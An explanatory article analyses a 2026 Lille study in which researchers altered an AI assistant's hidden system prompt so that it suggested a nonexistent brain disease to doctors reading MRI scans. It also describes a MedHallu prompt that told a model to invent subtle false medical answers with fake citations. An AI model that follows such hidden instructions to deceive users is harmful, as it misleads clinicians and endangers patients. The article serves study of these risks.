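# The Lille hospital study of doctors who accepted an AI-suggested disease that does not exist

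## How doctors use AI to list possible diagnoses, and how it can mislead them

In August 2026, researchers at Lille University Hospital in France published *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested a nonexistent brain disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", to doctors reading MRI scans. Of the 41 doctors, 18 (44%) put the disease on their own list of possible diagnoses, according to 山下 (2026) in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, an article for the Japanese outlet ITmedia. All 18 had six months or less of training in neuroradiology, the specialty that reads images of the brain and spine.

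### The list and its order

A differential diagnosis is a doctor's ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Brain MRI tends to produce long lists because unrelated diseases can look alike on a scan. For example, the rim of a ring-enhancing lesion lights up after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent, while the middle stays dark. *Comparative Analysis of Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy and Post-contrast Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Bode, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that very different kinds of damage can produce this ring. The cause may be a bacterial abscess, tuberculosis, a tapeworm cyst, a tumour that began in the brain or spread to it, a patch of demyelination (loss of the insulation around nerve fibres), a recent stroke or a healing bleed.

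Doctors treat a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, by cutting out as much of it as they can, but they treat a brain abscess by draining it with a needle and giving antimicrobial drugs. *The value of whole lesion ADC histogram profiling*, which compares the two conditions, warns that confusing them delays the right treatment and can lead to unnecessary major brain surgery.

The doctor ranks the candidates by likelihood and looks for findings that separate them. Among the 45 patients whom Bode and colleagues studied at a hospital in Raipur, India, infection had caused 28 of the lesions and tumours 8, so infection is a good first guess in Raipur, though perhaps not elsewhere. Dead tissue at the centre of the lesion did not help tell the causes apart, because 43 of the 45 patients had it. A measurement of how freely water moves inside the lesion was more useful. It was low in 25 of the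 28 infections and 2 of the 8 tumours, so a low reading raised the odds of infection against tumour from 3.5 to 1 to 12.5 to 1. These numbers are small, and the measurement can mislead. Some lung cancers that have spread to the brain look like abscesses on it, according to *The role of magnetic resonance imaging in the management of brain metastases*.

Including the right disease in a list of possible diagnoses is a different skill from ranking it first. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-old AI model, with board-certified radiologists on 127 brain tumours. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 50.4% of cases and in its top three in 85.0%, compared with 69.3% and 80.7% for the radiologists. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the model worked from written radiology reports while the radiologists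 had only images and basic demographics. Still, the results suggest why a doctor might use such a model to list possible diagnoses but not to choose among them.

A disease listed second or third still matters, because doctors also test for diseases they don't think are the most likely. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* sets out the standard model, which Pauker and colleagues described in 1980. A disease is too unlikely to act on if its probability is below a "test threshold". The doctor tests for it if the probability is above that threshold, and treats it without further tests if the probability is above a higher "treatment threshold". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doctor gives glioblastoma a 70% chance and abscess 20%. Missing an abscess is dangerous and an extra scan is fairly harmless, so the test threshold for abscess might be 5%. The doctor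 would then order the scan while still thinking a tumour more likely.

That is good medicine when the second entry is a real possibility. With "neurocadmiumatosis" in second place, the same habit could lead to a blood test for cadmium, a delay and a worried patient, all for a disease that does not exist. Most of the 18 Lille doctors placed it second or third, below the correct answer. The harm would depend on how seriously they took it, since a doctor who rates an entry below the test threshold would not act on it.

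### From a typed description to a list

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text and answers questions in prose. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. By 2023, doctors in research settings had LLM tools for diagnosis. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), the clinician opened a screen that already contained the patient's history and a suggested first question to send.

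A template from Munich is one example of such a question. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, gave it to nine radiology residents, doctors in specialist training. It tells the model to act as a senior neuroradiologist and rank the three most likely diagnoses in a table, with a column for explanations. The doctor adds the medical history and a description of the image, and the model fills in the table.

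Errors can enter through the doctor's description of the scan. Many models now accept images as well as text, and the Lille team had already compared some with radiologists on hard cases in *Comparison between multimodal foundation models and radiologists* (Le Guellec, Bruge and colleagues, 2025). But the Munich group told its residents that screenshots helped only marginally and that a detailed written description mattered most. The group's earlier trial, *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), found inaccurate information in what residents typed in 9.2% of cases. For example, one resident described a malformation of blood vessels as outside the brain tissue when it was inside.

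*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* treats describing a scan as the relatively easy part, and getting from description to diagnosis as what separates junior radiologists from senior ones. In Munich, however, some residents did not know enough anatomy to write an accurate description. If both are right, the doctors who have the most to gain from an LLM's list of diagnoses are also the most likely to give it a bad description.

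Whoever runs an AI assistant can give the model a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions that it receives before the doctor's message. These instructions usually cover the assistant's role, its tone and the format of its answers, but they can also tell it to give false answers. *MedHallu* (2025), a test of whether models can detect false medical answers, used a system prompt to generate those answers. The instructions were to use technical language, realistic journal names and citations of studies that do not exist, and to avoid outlandish claims because subtle errors are harder to detect. A user who saw only the output would have had no sign of these instructions.

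The Lille researchers altered the system prompt so that the LLM would include an invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", among its suggested diagnoses. The experiment therefore tested the doctors, and it provides little evidence of how often an LLM would suggest a nonexistent disease on its own.

An LLM can do so, though, because of how it learns. It starts by learning to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, none of it labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that large models rarely misspell because spelling follows consistent patterns. A fact like a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date can only produce a plausible-looking one.

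OpenAI's examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, but the names of rare diseases also seem to fit the argument well. These names have a regular form. In neurocysticercosis, the medical name for the tapeworm cysts mentioned above, "neuro-" refers to the nervous system, the middle part gives the cause, and "-osis" is the ending. The form of a name doesn't show whether the disease exists, and the training text may mention a rare disease only a few times. A model can therefore produce a correctly formed name for a disease that does not exist.

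Later training is supposed to remove such errors but often doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking a hard exam. Most tests of LLMs give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its 2025 models on a test of factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got almost as many right (22%), but only 26% wrong. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A doctor who asks for exactly three diagnoses may leave the model little room to do so.

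### Three ways for an entry to be wrong

AI can also mislead a doctor by suggesting a real disease that doesn't fit the patient. In the first Munich trial, a resident described a lesion as "juxtacortical", meaning just beneath the brain's outer layer. The patient had a rare tumour, but the word is so strongly associated with multiple sclerosis that the AI's answer favoured that disease. Everything in such an answer can be true of multiple sclerosis, so the doctor has to go back to the scan and the patient to catch the mistake.

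A false fact about a real disease is easier to look up. Kim and colleagues went through the logs of the same trial and found 13 false statements across 113 cases. Nine misdescribed how a disease looks on a scan, and four confused anatomical locations. The radiologists who checked the logs classified none of the 13 as an invented disease. The tool had live web access and cited an average of 13 internet sources per answer, but this did not prevent the errors. The radiologists checked the logs against Radiopaedia, a reference website, and a doctor could do the same in a few minutes.

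An AI's list of possible diagnoses can also include a disease that does not exist, such as "neurocadmiumatosis" or "Vorliera syndrome". Researchers made up the second for *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of how LLMs respond to patients' mistaken beliefs. In one example from the study, a simulated patient mentioned the syndrome, and within one turn the model had replaced its correct first choice with it. In principle, this is the easiest kind of error to expose, because a search for the name should find no such disease in the medical literature. But a doctor may not think to search, since real rare diseases also have odd names, and someone new to neuroradiology often comes across real ones for the first time.

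Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations. The Munich group counted statements inconsistent with widely accepted radiological knowledge, which excludes a real disease that fits the patient badly. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content, which could include all three errors. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things. The narrower and more common definition of a hallucination is a false or invented statement that an LLM presents as fact.

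Some clinicians object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, and an LLM's error involves no perception. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports a 2023 exchange of letters in *JAMA Internal Medicine* about what to call these errors. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton proposed "confabulation", the clinical term for false statements that fill gaps in memory, partly because he thought "hallucination" stigmatised people who have hallucinations. The internist Teva Brender agreed about the stigma but objected that "confabulation", like "hallucination", makes the software sound alive. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, has since agreed with Thornton.

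Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" also causes confusion, because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for only one type of LLM error, the kind that persists however the question is worded. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* discusses another proposed term, "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk with no regard for accuracy. "Hallucination" remains the usual word, and the Lille team uses "hallucination by proxy" to mean that something an AI made up has entered a doctor's own diagnostic reasoning.

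### The doctor at the other end

Psychologists and radiologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Experience may not prevent it. Kim and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which both novice and experienced readers were susceptible. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that the bias can coexist with real benefit. Before they tried the tool, several of the Munich residents worried about relying on it too much and learning less radiology as a result.

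Automation bias may not be the right description of what happened in Lille. The term fits best when a doctor has grounds to reject the advice but follows it anyway. A beginner who has never heard of a disease may have no such grounds, in which case the problem is closer to a lack of knowledge. The two problems need different remedies, because warning doctors about relying too much on AI doesn't teach them which diseases exist.

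In France the beginner is usually an *interne*, the equivalent of a resident. What's Up Doc's *Face aux cadences infernales, qu’est‑ce qui fait tenir les internes en médecine ?* (2026) lists patchy support from senior doctors among the difficulties *internes* face. This affects safety because a senior doctor's review is the obvious place to catch a bad entry on a resident's list of possible diagnoses. Students compete for entry to residency, and an oral clinical exam counts for 30% of their mark, according to What's Up Doc's *« Une quantité astronomique d’étudiants ont eu accès à des réponses »* (2026).

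France has no separate residency in neuroradiology. Future neuroradiologists train in radiology as a whole, normally for five years, and change posts every six months. Six months of neuroradiology is therefore about one post, and a resident may be well into radiology training but still new to neuroradiology. The nine residents in the Munich tutorial study had likewise spent an average of about 19 months in radiology but just over two months in neuroradiology.

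## The Lille experiment: what was done and what was found

Bastien Le Guellec, the first author of the Lille study, is a neuroradiologist at the hospital. The team had earlier compared AI models with radiologists and found that an AI suggestion raised radiologists' accuracy on hard cases from 47.2% to 56.0%. In the new experiment, the team made the suggestion false.

### The set-up

山下 reports that the altered system prompt made the assistant offer "neurocadmiumatosis" as the most likely diagnosis. A doctor who copied the AI's ranking would have put the invented disease above the correct answer.

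Because neurocadmiumatosis is an invented disease, every doctor who listed it must have got it from the assistant. If the researchers had planted a real but wrong disease, such as multiple sclerosis in a patient with a tumour, some doctors might have thought of it on their own. The researchers would then have needed a second group of doctors, working without the planted suggestion, to find out how many.

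The name is also a clever choice, because cadmium does harm the brain. Arruebarrena, Hawe and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of Cadmium Neurotoxicity*, describe it as a heavy metal that increasingly contaminates food and drink. It enters the nervous system through the channels that normally carry zinc and calcium, and long exposure at low doses is a particular danger there. Other metals cause real brain diseases that show up on MRI, such as Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. Remembering some toxicology might therefore have made the suggestion more believable to a doctor. A hasty web search could also have misled them, since searching for "cadmium" and "brain" brings up real papers on the damage cadmium does.

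The team recruited 41 doctors, some in hospital and some online, to diagnose brain MRI scans with the LLM's help, and compared their accuracy before and after they talked to it. The doctors could presumably have asked it what neurocadmiumatosis was, but that would have been a poor check, because the same model would have answered under the same hidden instructions.

山下 does not name the model, or say how many cases there were or how many included the invented disease. That last number matters to the result because a single suggestion of neurocadmiumatosis would have been harder to catch than repeated ones, which might have revealed the trick. 山下 also omits the doctors' grades, giving only how long they had trained in neuroradiology.

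The article also doesn't cover whether the doctors could search the web during the task, which is probably its most important gap. If they could, the 18 who listed the disease either didn't look it up or did and listed it anyway. If they couldn't, the experiment removed the easiest defence doctors have at work. It is also unclear whether the researchers told the participants afterwards that the disease was fake. Hopefully they did, since most were beginners who might otherwise remember it as real.

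### Who listed the disease

Fifteen of the 18 doctors who accepted the disease kept the correct diagnosis first and put neurocadmiumatosis second or third. They seem to have compromised by adding the AI's top suggestion below their own answer.

The paper does not describe the other three lists. Those doctors may have put the invented disease first, or put a real but wrong disease first and the invented one lower down. At most 3 of the 41 doctors (7%) therefore made the AI's top suggestion their own top diagnosis.

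Training in neuroradiology separated the doctors sharply:

| Training in neuroradiology | Listed the disease | Left it off | Share who listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or less | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| More than six months | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| All doctors | 18 | 23 | 44% |

The overall 44% therefore depends heavily on how many doctors the team recruited from each group. At the same rates, it would have been about 35% with equal numbers in the two groups and 69% with beginners alone.

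The 23 doctors who left the disease off their lists may have done so for different reasons. An experienced doctor may have known that there is no such disease. Another may not have known whether it existed, but had enough good candidates to fill the list without it. The difference matters because knowing which diseases exist would protect a doctor against invented ones in general, while having better candidates helps only on scans the doctor already understands fairly well.

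The 18 beginners who accepted the nonexistent disease and the eight who left it out of their answers all had no more than six months of neuroradiology. The eight may have looked the disease up, distrusted AI in general, or felt sure of their own diagnosis. Each explanation would suggest a different lesson for teaching residents, but the published figures don't show which is right.

### Confidence and accuracy

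The doctors who accepted the disease weren't very confident in it, giving it a median rating of 37%, compared with 80% for the diagnosis they put first. These medians add up to more than 100%, so the doctors probably rated each diagnosis separately instead of dividing 100% among the candidates. That makes it risky to treat the 37% as a literal probability.

Even so, 37% is high for a disease that does not exist, and far above the 5% test threshold in the made-up abscess example. 山下 reports no data on whether any of these doctors would have ordered a cadmium test.

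Across all 41 doctors, accuracy rose from 52% before the conversation with the assistant to 61% after it, about the same gain as in the team's earlier study. The assistant may have contributed to this gain even while promoting a fictitious disease, by making good suggestions further down its list or in cases where it did not mention neurocadmiumatosis. Some of the gain may also have come from looking at the scans a second time. Separating the two effects would take a comparison group that looked twice without the assistant, and 山下 mentions no such group.

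Researchers commonly count an answer as correct whenever the right disease is in first place, so an invented disease in second or third place does not lower a doctor's score. A hospital that tracked only this kind of accuracy would have seen its doctors improve and would have missed the 15 who listed the right disease first and a nonexistent one below it.

Each doctor probably diagnosed several cases, although the exact number is missing. If each had diagnosed only one, 21 correct answers out of 41 would have been 51% and 22 would have been 54%, so a result of 52% would have been impossible.

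If the assistant offered the invented disease in only one case, that scan may have been one of the easier ones. Of the 18 doctors who accepted the disease, 15 (83%) listed the correct diagnosis first, well above the whole group's 61% accuracy, even though all 18 were beginners. If so, the experiment could understate the danger, because beginners who had no good answer might have ranked neurocadmiumatosis first instead of below the correct diagnosis.

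The gain in accuracy did not differ between the doctors who accepted the disease and those who rejected it. This suggests that accepting the disease did not cancel out the benefit of using the assistant, but the two groups differed in experience. All 18 accepters were beginners, while 15 of the 23 rejecters had more than six months of training. *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, a summary of another 2026 study that Le Guellec co-wrote, reports that less experienced clinicians tend to gain more from an LLM's help with brain MRI, so the accepters might have been expected to gain more than the rejecters. That they didn't could mean that accepting the invented disease reduced their gain, or it could be chance, given how few doctors took part. It would be fairer to compare the 18 beginners who accepted the disease with the 8 who rejected it, though 8 people are too few to show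 much.

### The term "hallucination by proxy"

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) sorts medical hallucinations into types such as wrong facts, wrongly described procedures and fabricated research data. All of these are errors in what the model writes. The Lille team coined "hallucination by proxy" for the next step, when a doctor accepts the model's error. The term may remind doctors of "Munchausen syndrome by proxy", in which a carer fakes or causes an illness in someone else.

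The separate name is useful because a model can invent a disease without any doctor accepting it, as happened with the 15 more experienced doctors, and because fixing the model no longer helps the patient once a doctor has accepted the disease. By then the disease is on a list with the doctor's name on it, and a colleague who reads the list may not know that an AI suggested one of the entries.

The term "hallucination" fits the experiment a little loosely, because the assistant was instructed to name neurocadmiumatosis. More importantly, the term suggests a firm false belief, but a doctor who ranked the disease third with low confidence may only have meant that it was worth checking. The Lille count of 18 doesn't distinguish that doctor from one who was convinced.

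## How much the Lille numbers can bear

### The headline, word by word

The headline of 山下's article translates roughly as "44% of residents trusted a nonexistent disease name that AI generated". Most of those words need some correction, but not every correction makes the result look smaller.

The 44% is a share of all 41 doctors, who are described as physicians, not residents, in the text under the headline. The 15 with more than six months of neuroradiology may have included fully qualified specialists. If all 15 were specialists and all 26 beginners were residents, the figure for residents would be 69%, and the headline figure would be too low. But a neurologist with twenty years in practice and no neuroradiology training would also count as a beginner, so some of the 26 may not have been residents either.

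"Trusted" is the least justified word, and "considered" would have been fairer, since most of the 18 ranked the disease below the right answer and at most 3 put it first.

The researchers, not the AI, came up with the name. The figure still measures how doctors respond to that name, but the experiment doesn't show whether a disease people invent to be convincing is more or less convincing than one a model invents by accident.

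Finally, the study tested only one invented disease. Japanese nouns don't mark the plural, so the headline is accurate on this point, but an English retelling could easily turn it into "AI-invented diseases", which would suggest that doctors accepted several. Doctors might have accepted a different invented name much more or much less often. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays with a mix of right and wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy on all eight, but the size of the drop varied widely. Doctors did fairly well on one X-ray whatever the advice, while the gap was large on two others, which had abnormalities in places that readers often overlook. A study that used only one of those X-rays could have found a small effect or a large one, depending on which it used.

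A more accurate headline would be "18 of 41 doctors, all new to neuroradiology, listed a disease researchers had made up, mostly below the right answer".

### What 41 doctors can show

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off a percentage might be because of who happened to take part. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples and counts of zero.

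| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the disease, all doctors | 18 of 41 | 44% | 30% to 59% |
| Listed it, six months of training or less | 18 of 26 | 69% | 50% to 84% |
| Listed it, more than six months | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| Ranked it first (at most) | 3 of 41 | 7% | 3% to 19% |

The interval for all doctors is the least useful of the four, because it applies only to groups with the same mix of beginners and experienced doctors. The figure for beginners is more useful but imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from half of similar doctors to more than four in five.

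The finding that none of the 15 experienced doctors listed the disease needs the most care. Even if one experienced doctor in ten would list it, a group of 15 would include no such doctor about a fifth of the time (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). If the true rate were one in five, this would happen only about 3.5% of the time, which is roughly why the interval stops there. So the experiment can't show that experienced doctors are immune, and in other experiments wrong advice has misled experienced doctors too.

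The difference between the two groups is much firmer than any of the percentages. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if training had nothing to do with it. There are about 202 billion ways to choose 18 people out of 41. In only about 1.56 million of them do all 18 come from the 26 beginners:

C(26,18) / C(41,18) = 1,562,275 / 202,112,640,600 ≈ 0.0000077

That is about 1 in 129,000. The usual two-sided test also counts the splits at least as surprising in the other direction, where nearly all the experienced doctors and few of the beginners list the disease. This brings the total to about 0.000009, or roughly 1 in 110,000.

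This calculation assumes that each doctor decided alone. If several beginners from one department did the task in the same room and talked about it, the study had fewer than 41 independent decisions. That would weaken the evidence, though probably not enough to matter. With half as many doctors and about the same rates (9 of 13 beginners against 0 of 7 others), the probability would still be about 0.5%.

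The intervals are also calculated as if the 41 doctors were a random sample from a larger group, but these doctors had agreed to test an AI assistant. Volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

### Where the six-month line came from

山下 doesn't report whether the Lille team chose the six-month cut-off before or after seeing the results. This matters because researchers who try several cut-offs and report the one with the clearest result can make a weak pattern look strong.

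There are innocent reasons for choosing a six-month cutoff. Kim and colleagues recruited only residents with less than six months of neuroradiology experience for their tutorial study in Munich, because they wanted readers who couldn't solve most cases from memory. Six months is also about the length of one post in French radiology training, so it is a natural boundary between newer and more experienced residents. But a natural boundary is also easy to choose after seeing the results.

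Choosing how to divide the doctors after seeing their answers would not matter much for the Fisher test. In the most suspicious case, the team would have ranked the doctors by experience, found the most experienced one who had listed the disease, and drawn the line just above that person. The group above the line would then necessarily contain no acceptances. But it would contain 15 people only if the 15 most experienced doctors had all left the disease off their lists, and the probability of that happening by chance is the same 1 in 129,000 (ignoring ties). If the team had instead tried 20 characteristics of the doctors and reported the one with the strongest result, multiplying the two-sided probability by 20 would still give about 1 in 5,600.

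A cutoff chosen after the results were in would do more damage to the 0% itself. If the team placed it so that the group contained no acceptances, the 0% is partly a result of that choice, and the upper limit of 20% no longer holds. Another 15 doctors with seven or eight months of training might well include some who list the disease.

The study also doesn't establish six months as the point at which doctors become safe. The 15 experienced doctors could have had eight months of neuroradiology or fifteen years. If most had years, the experiment contains almost no information about doctors just past six months. A plot of each doctor's months of training against their answer would settle this and show whether the eight beginners who rejected the disease were the ones closest to six months.

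### What else differed between the groups

Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the split, but neuroradiology training may not be the cause. The researchers couldn't assign doctors more or less training, and doctors with more of it are likely to differ in other ways.

Doctors with more neuroradiology experience are probably also older and more experienced in general. In the Université de Lille's training plan for radiologists, the *Diplôme d'études spécialisées de radiologie et imagerie médicale*, residents spend their first two semesters on imaging techniques and emergencies. They study neuroimaging during the next six semesters, as one of eleven areas of the body or fields of imaging, and concentrate on one to three of these in their final year. Someone with more than six months of neuroradiology has therefore probably seen far more scans of every kind. They may also have chosen the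 field because they like it, and may have read more about it for the same reason.

The doctors may also have differed in specialty. *The Expertise Paradox*, a study of LLM help with brain MRI that Le Guellec co-wrote, recruited four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four residents in neurology or neurosurgery. The last four had no formal radiology training, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. If the Lille team recruited its 41 doctors in a similar way, some of the "beginners" may not have been radiologists. 山下 gives no breakdown by specialty or age.

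The breakdown would be informative because neurology residents know a lot about brain diseases but much less about reading scans. If they rejected neurocadmiumatosis while radiology residents with equally little neuroradiology accepted it, that would suggest that knowing which diseases exist protects doctors. If the neurology residents accepted it just as often, skill at reading scans would seem more important, perhaps because a doctor who can read the scan doesn't need the assistant's ideas.

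A less obvious problem is that some doctors took part in the hospital and others online, and the two groups may have contained different shares of beginners. Someone at home can look up an unfamiliar disease in another browser tab. A junior resident in the hospital may have been using a tool that senior colleagues in the same department had given them, which is a good reason to take its suggestions seriously. If most beginners did the experiment in the hospital and most specialists did it online, the difference between beginners and specialists could partly reflect deference to the people running the study.

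Distrust of AI among experienced doctors is another possible explanation, and there is some evidence for it, but it seems unlikely to have produced 15 rejections out of 15. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by human experts, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who had less training in X-rays, showed no significant difference. But the radiologists' diagnoses were about as accurate under either label, so their lower opinion of AI didn't stop them from following the advice.

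### Why an expert might reject an unfamiliar name

The most convincing explanation is that experienced neuroradiologists reject the name because they would expect to have heard of the disease if it existed. Psychologists call this a lack-of-knowledge inference. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) gives the example of a man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon because he would have remembered it.

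In the first experiment, 14 undergraduates read short scenarios and rated how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the student judges whether she has seen a robin and forgotten it. Students treated her failure to remember as strong evidence that she hadn't seen one if she knew a lot about birds, but as little evidence if she was a five-year-old who knew very little about them. Across all the scenarios, the average rating was −1.46 when an expert couldn't recall the fact and −0.10 when a novice couldn't.

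The students also drew a stronger conclusion when the forgotten thing was important. This may have helped the experienced doctors in Lille, since the assistant offered neurocadmiumatosis as the most likely diagnosis. A specialist who can believe in an obscure disease at the bottom of a list will find it harder to believe that the best explanation of a scan is a disease they have never come across in years of reading such scans.

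The participants were students judging imaginary people rather than doctors judging their own knowledge, so the experiment supports the idea but doesn't show that it applied in Lille. It also doesn't show how people decide that they know a subject well enough to draw the inference. Gentner and Collins suspected that people go by how many similar facts they can recall, but their second experiment ruled that out.

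Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect could be. The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that 2% of the diseases an assistant suggests are fake, and that no doctor has heard of any of the fakes. Suppose also that an expert fails to recognise 2% of the real diseases it suggests, while a novice fails to recognise 40%. Out of 1,000 suggestions:

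| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, so unfamiliar | 20 | 20 |
| Real but unfamiliar | about 20 | 392 |
| Chance that an unfamiliar name is fake | 51% | 5% |

Not recognising a disease's name is much stronger evidence of a fake for an expert than for a novice. Fakes are always unfamiliar, but the expert fails to recognise only one real disease in 50, so an unfamiliar name multiplies the expert's odds of a fake by 50. It multiplies the novice's odds by only 2.5, because the novice fails to recognise two in five real diseases.

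The 2% is probably too high. Kim and colleagues found hallucinations in 5.1% of their residents' queries, but that figure includes every kind of false statement, and seven of the 20 affected answers involved misread screenshots or irrelevant sample images. If only 0.2% of suggested diseases were fake, an unfamiliar name would be fake 9% of the time for the expert and 0.5% of the time for the novice. The expert would then usually be wrong to dismiss a name just because it was unfamiliar. However common fakes are, an unfamiliar name is more likely to be fake for the expert than for the novice, but outright rejection is justified only if fakes are common enough.

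Even the 51% wouldn't fully explain why all 15 experienced doctors left the disease out. They presumably had other reasons too, such as a better explanation for what they saw on the scan. Rejecting unfamiliar names would also mean dismissing some real diseases, since about half of the names the expert doesn't recognise in the illustration belong to real diseases.

### Was listing it a mistake?

A beginner had decent reasons to put neurocadmiumatosis third, with low confidence. In the made-up numbers above, 95% of the names a novice doesn't recognise are real. Cadmium does damage the nervous system, so the name makes sense. The doctor may also have noticed that the assistant was generally useful. In the earlier brain tumour comparison, an older model's first choice was right about half the time. A doctor who knew only that an AI had ranked a suggestion first could have given it 50%, and the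 18 doctors gave a median of 37%.

On this view, the beginners treated the AI's suggestion much as a sensible person treats an unfamiliar idea from a knowledgeable stranger. They kept their own answer at the top of the list and left the suggestion on it in case it was right. Doctors learn to worry about the diagnosis they failed to consider, and leaving out a real disease can harm a patient far more than including a doubtful one.

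But a disease belongs on the list only if it could explain the findings. To judge that, a doctor has to know what the disease looks like on a scan. None of the 18 doctors could have known this about neurocadmiumatosis, because it doesn't exist. Their 37% must therefore have rested on the assistant's suggestion and whatever the name brought to mind. That is a weak basis for a number that another doctor may read as a clinical judgement.

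A nonexistent entry can also do harm when nobody believes in it much, for example by leading to needless tests. Bazerbachi (2026) puts the price of an MRI at about €250 to €300 in *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage*, a Lille medical thesis that Le Guellec supervised. The scan can take more than half an hour and is unpleasant for people with claustrophobia, and the contrast agent can have side effects. Bazerbachi also describes medical imaging as already overused. A repeat scan to look for signs of cadmium poisoning would add to that overuse and could never find the disease.

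If a doctor gives three diagnoses and one of them is fake, the fake one also takes the place of a real third candidate. Fifteen of the 18 doctors still had the right answer, because they had ranked it first. The lost place could matter more on a scan where the right answer was the doctor's third idea.

Listing the disease seems defensible as a reminder to look it up, but poor as a final answer. Which it was depends on whether the doctors had a chance to check and what they thought they were submitting. A resident noting ideas before talking to a senior doctor has done nothing wrong, but one who could have searched for the name and signed off on the list without doing so has skipped an easy step, even if they gave the disease a low confidence rating.

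### The comparisons that are missing

According to 山下, every doctor in the experiment saw the same invented disease, suggested by the same source. This can show that some doctors will list a disease that does not exist. To find out why, the team would have needed to compare them with other doctors who saw something slightly different.

The most useful addition to the study would be a real disease that clearly doesn't fit the scan, placed in the same top position as the fake one. If beginners listed it about as often as neurocadmiumatosis, they would be deferring to the assistant in general, and it would hardly matter that neurocadmiumatosis was fake. If they rejected the real disease and accepted the fake one, the danger would be names they can't evaluate. The difference matters for prevention, because software that checks every suggested disease against a medical dictionary would catch neurocadmiumatosis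 but not the real disease.

A follow-up study could suggest to the experienced doctors a real disease that fits the scan but is so rare that few specialists have heard of it. If they reject diseases because they haven't heard of them, they would probably reject this one too. That would make their fifteen correct rejections of the fake disease less impressive.

A third group could have received the name from a colleague instead of an AI. Beginners might accept a strange disease even more readily from a senior neuroradiologist, in which case the experiment mostly measures the effect of inexperience. Existing evidence doesn't settle how much the source matters. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a person made no significant difference to accuracy. But *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when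 reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, found that doctors were more accurate overall when they thought the advice came from an AI. All the advice in the follow-up was correct, so neither result translates easily to an invented disease.

A follow-up study could also vary the name's position in the list. If the assistant had listed neurocadmiumatosis third instead of first, some doctors might have dropped it. Others might have accepted it more readily, because a strange name attracts less attention at the bottom of a list.

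All of this would take many more people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 69% to 40%, researchers would need about 42 beginners in each group, and the Lille team had 26 in total. But small comparison groups can work when the question is simpler. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that randomly assigned 44 physicians to ChatGPT suggestions with or without deliberate errors.

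## Experiments that planted errors in what doctors were shown

The 44 physicians in that trial worked in Pakistan and had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically, according to the trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

Between June and August 2025, each doctor spent up to 75 minutes diagnosing six fictitious patients from written descriptions. The doctors could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT at the time. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 of the doctors. For the other 22, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used it.

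In *Trust or Verify?*, the plan that Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered before the trial let the doctors also use conventional reference sources, so they could check a suspicious recommendation. The Lille doctors may not have been able to do this.

According to the plan, the doctor named three possible diagnoses for each case and listed the findings for and against each. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, and correct findings earned more. The doctor then chose a top diagnosis, for up to two points, and suggested next steps. A doctor who put an invented disease third would lose points even with the right answer first, which would not happen under the usual measure, which scores only the first diagnosis.

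Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in:

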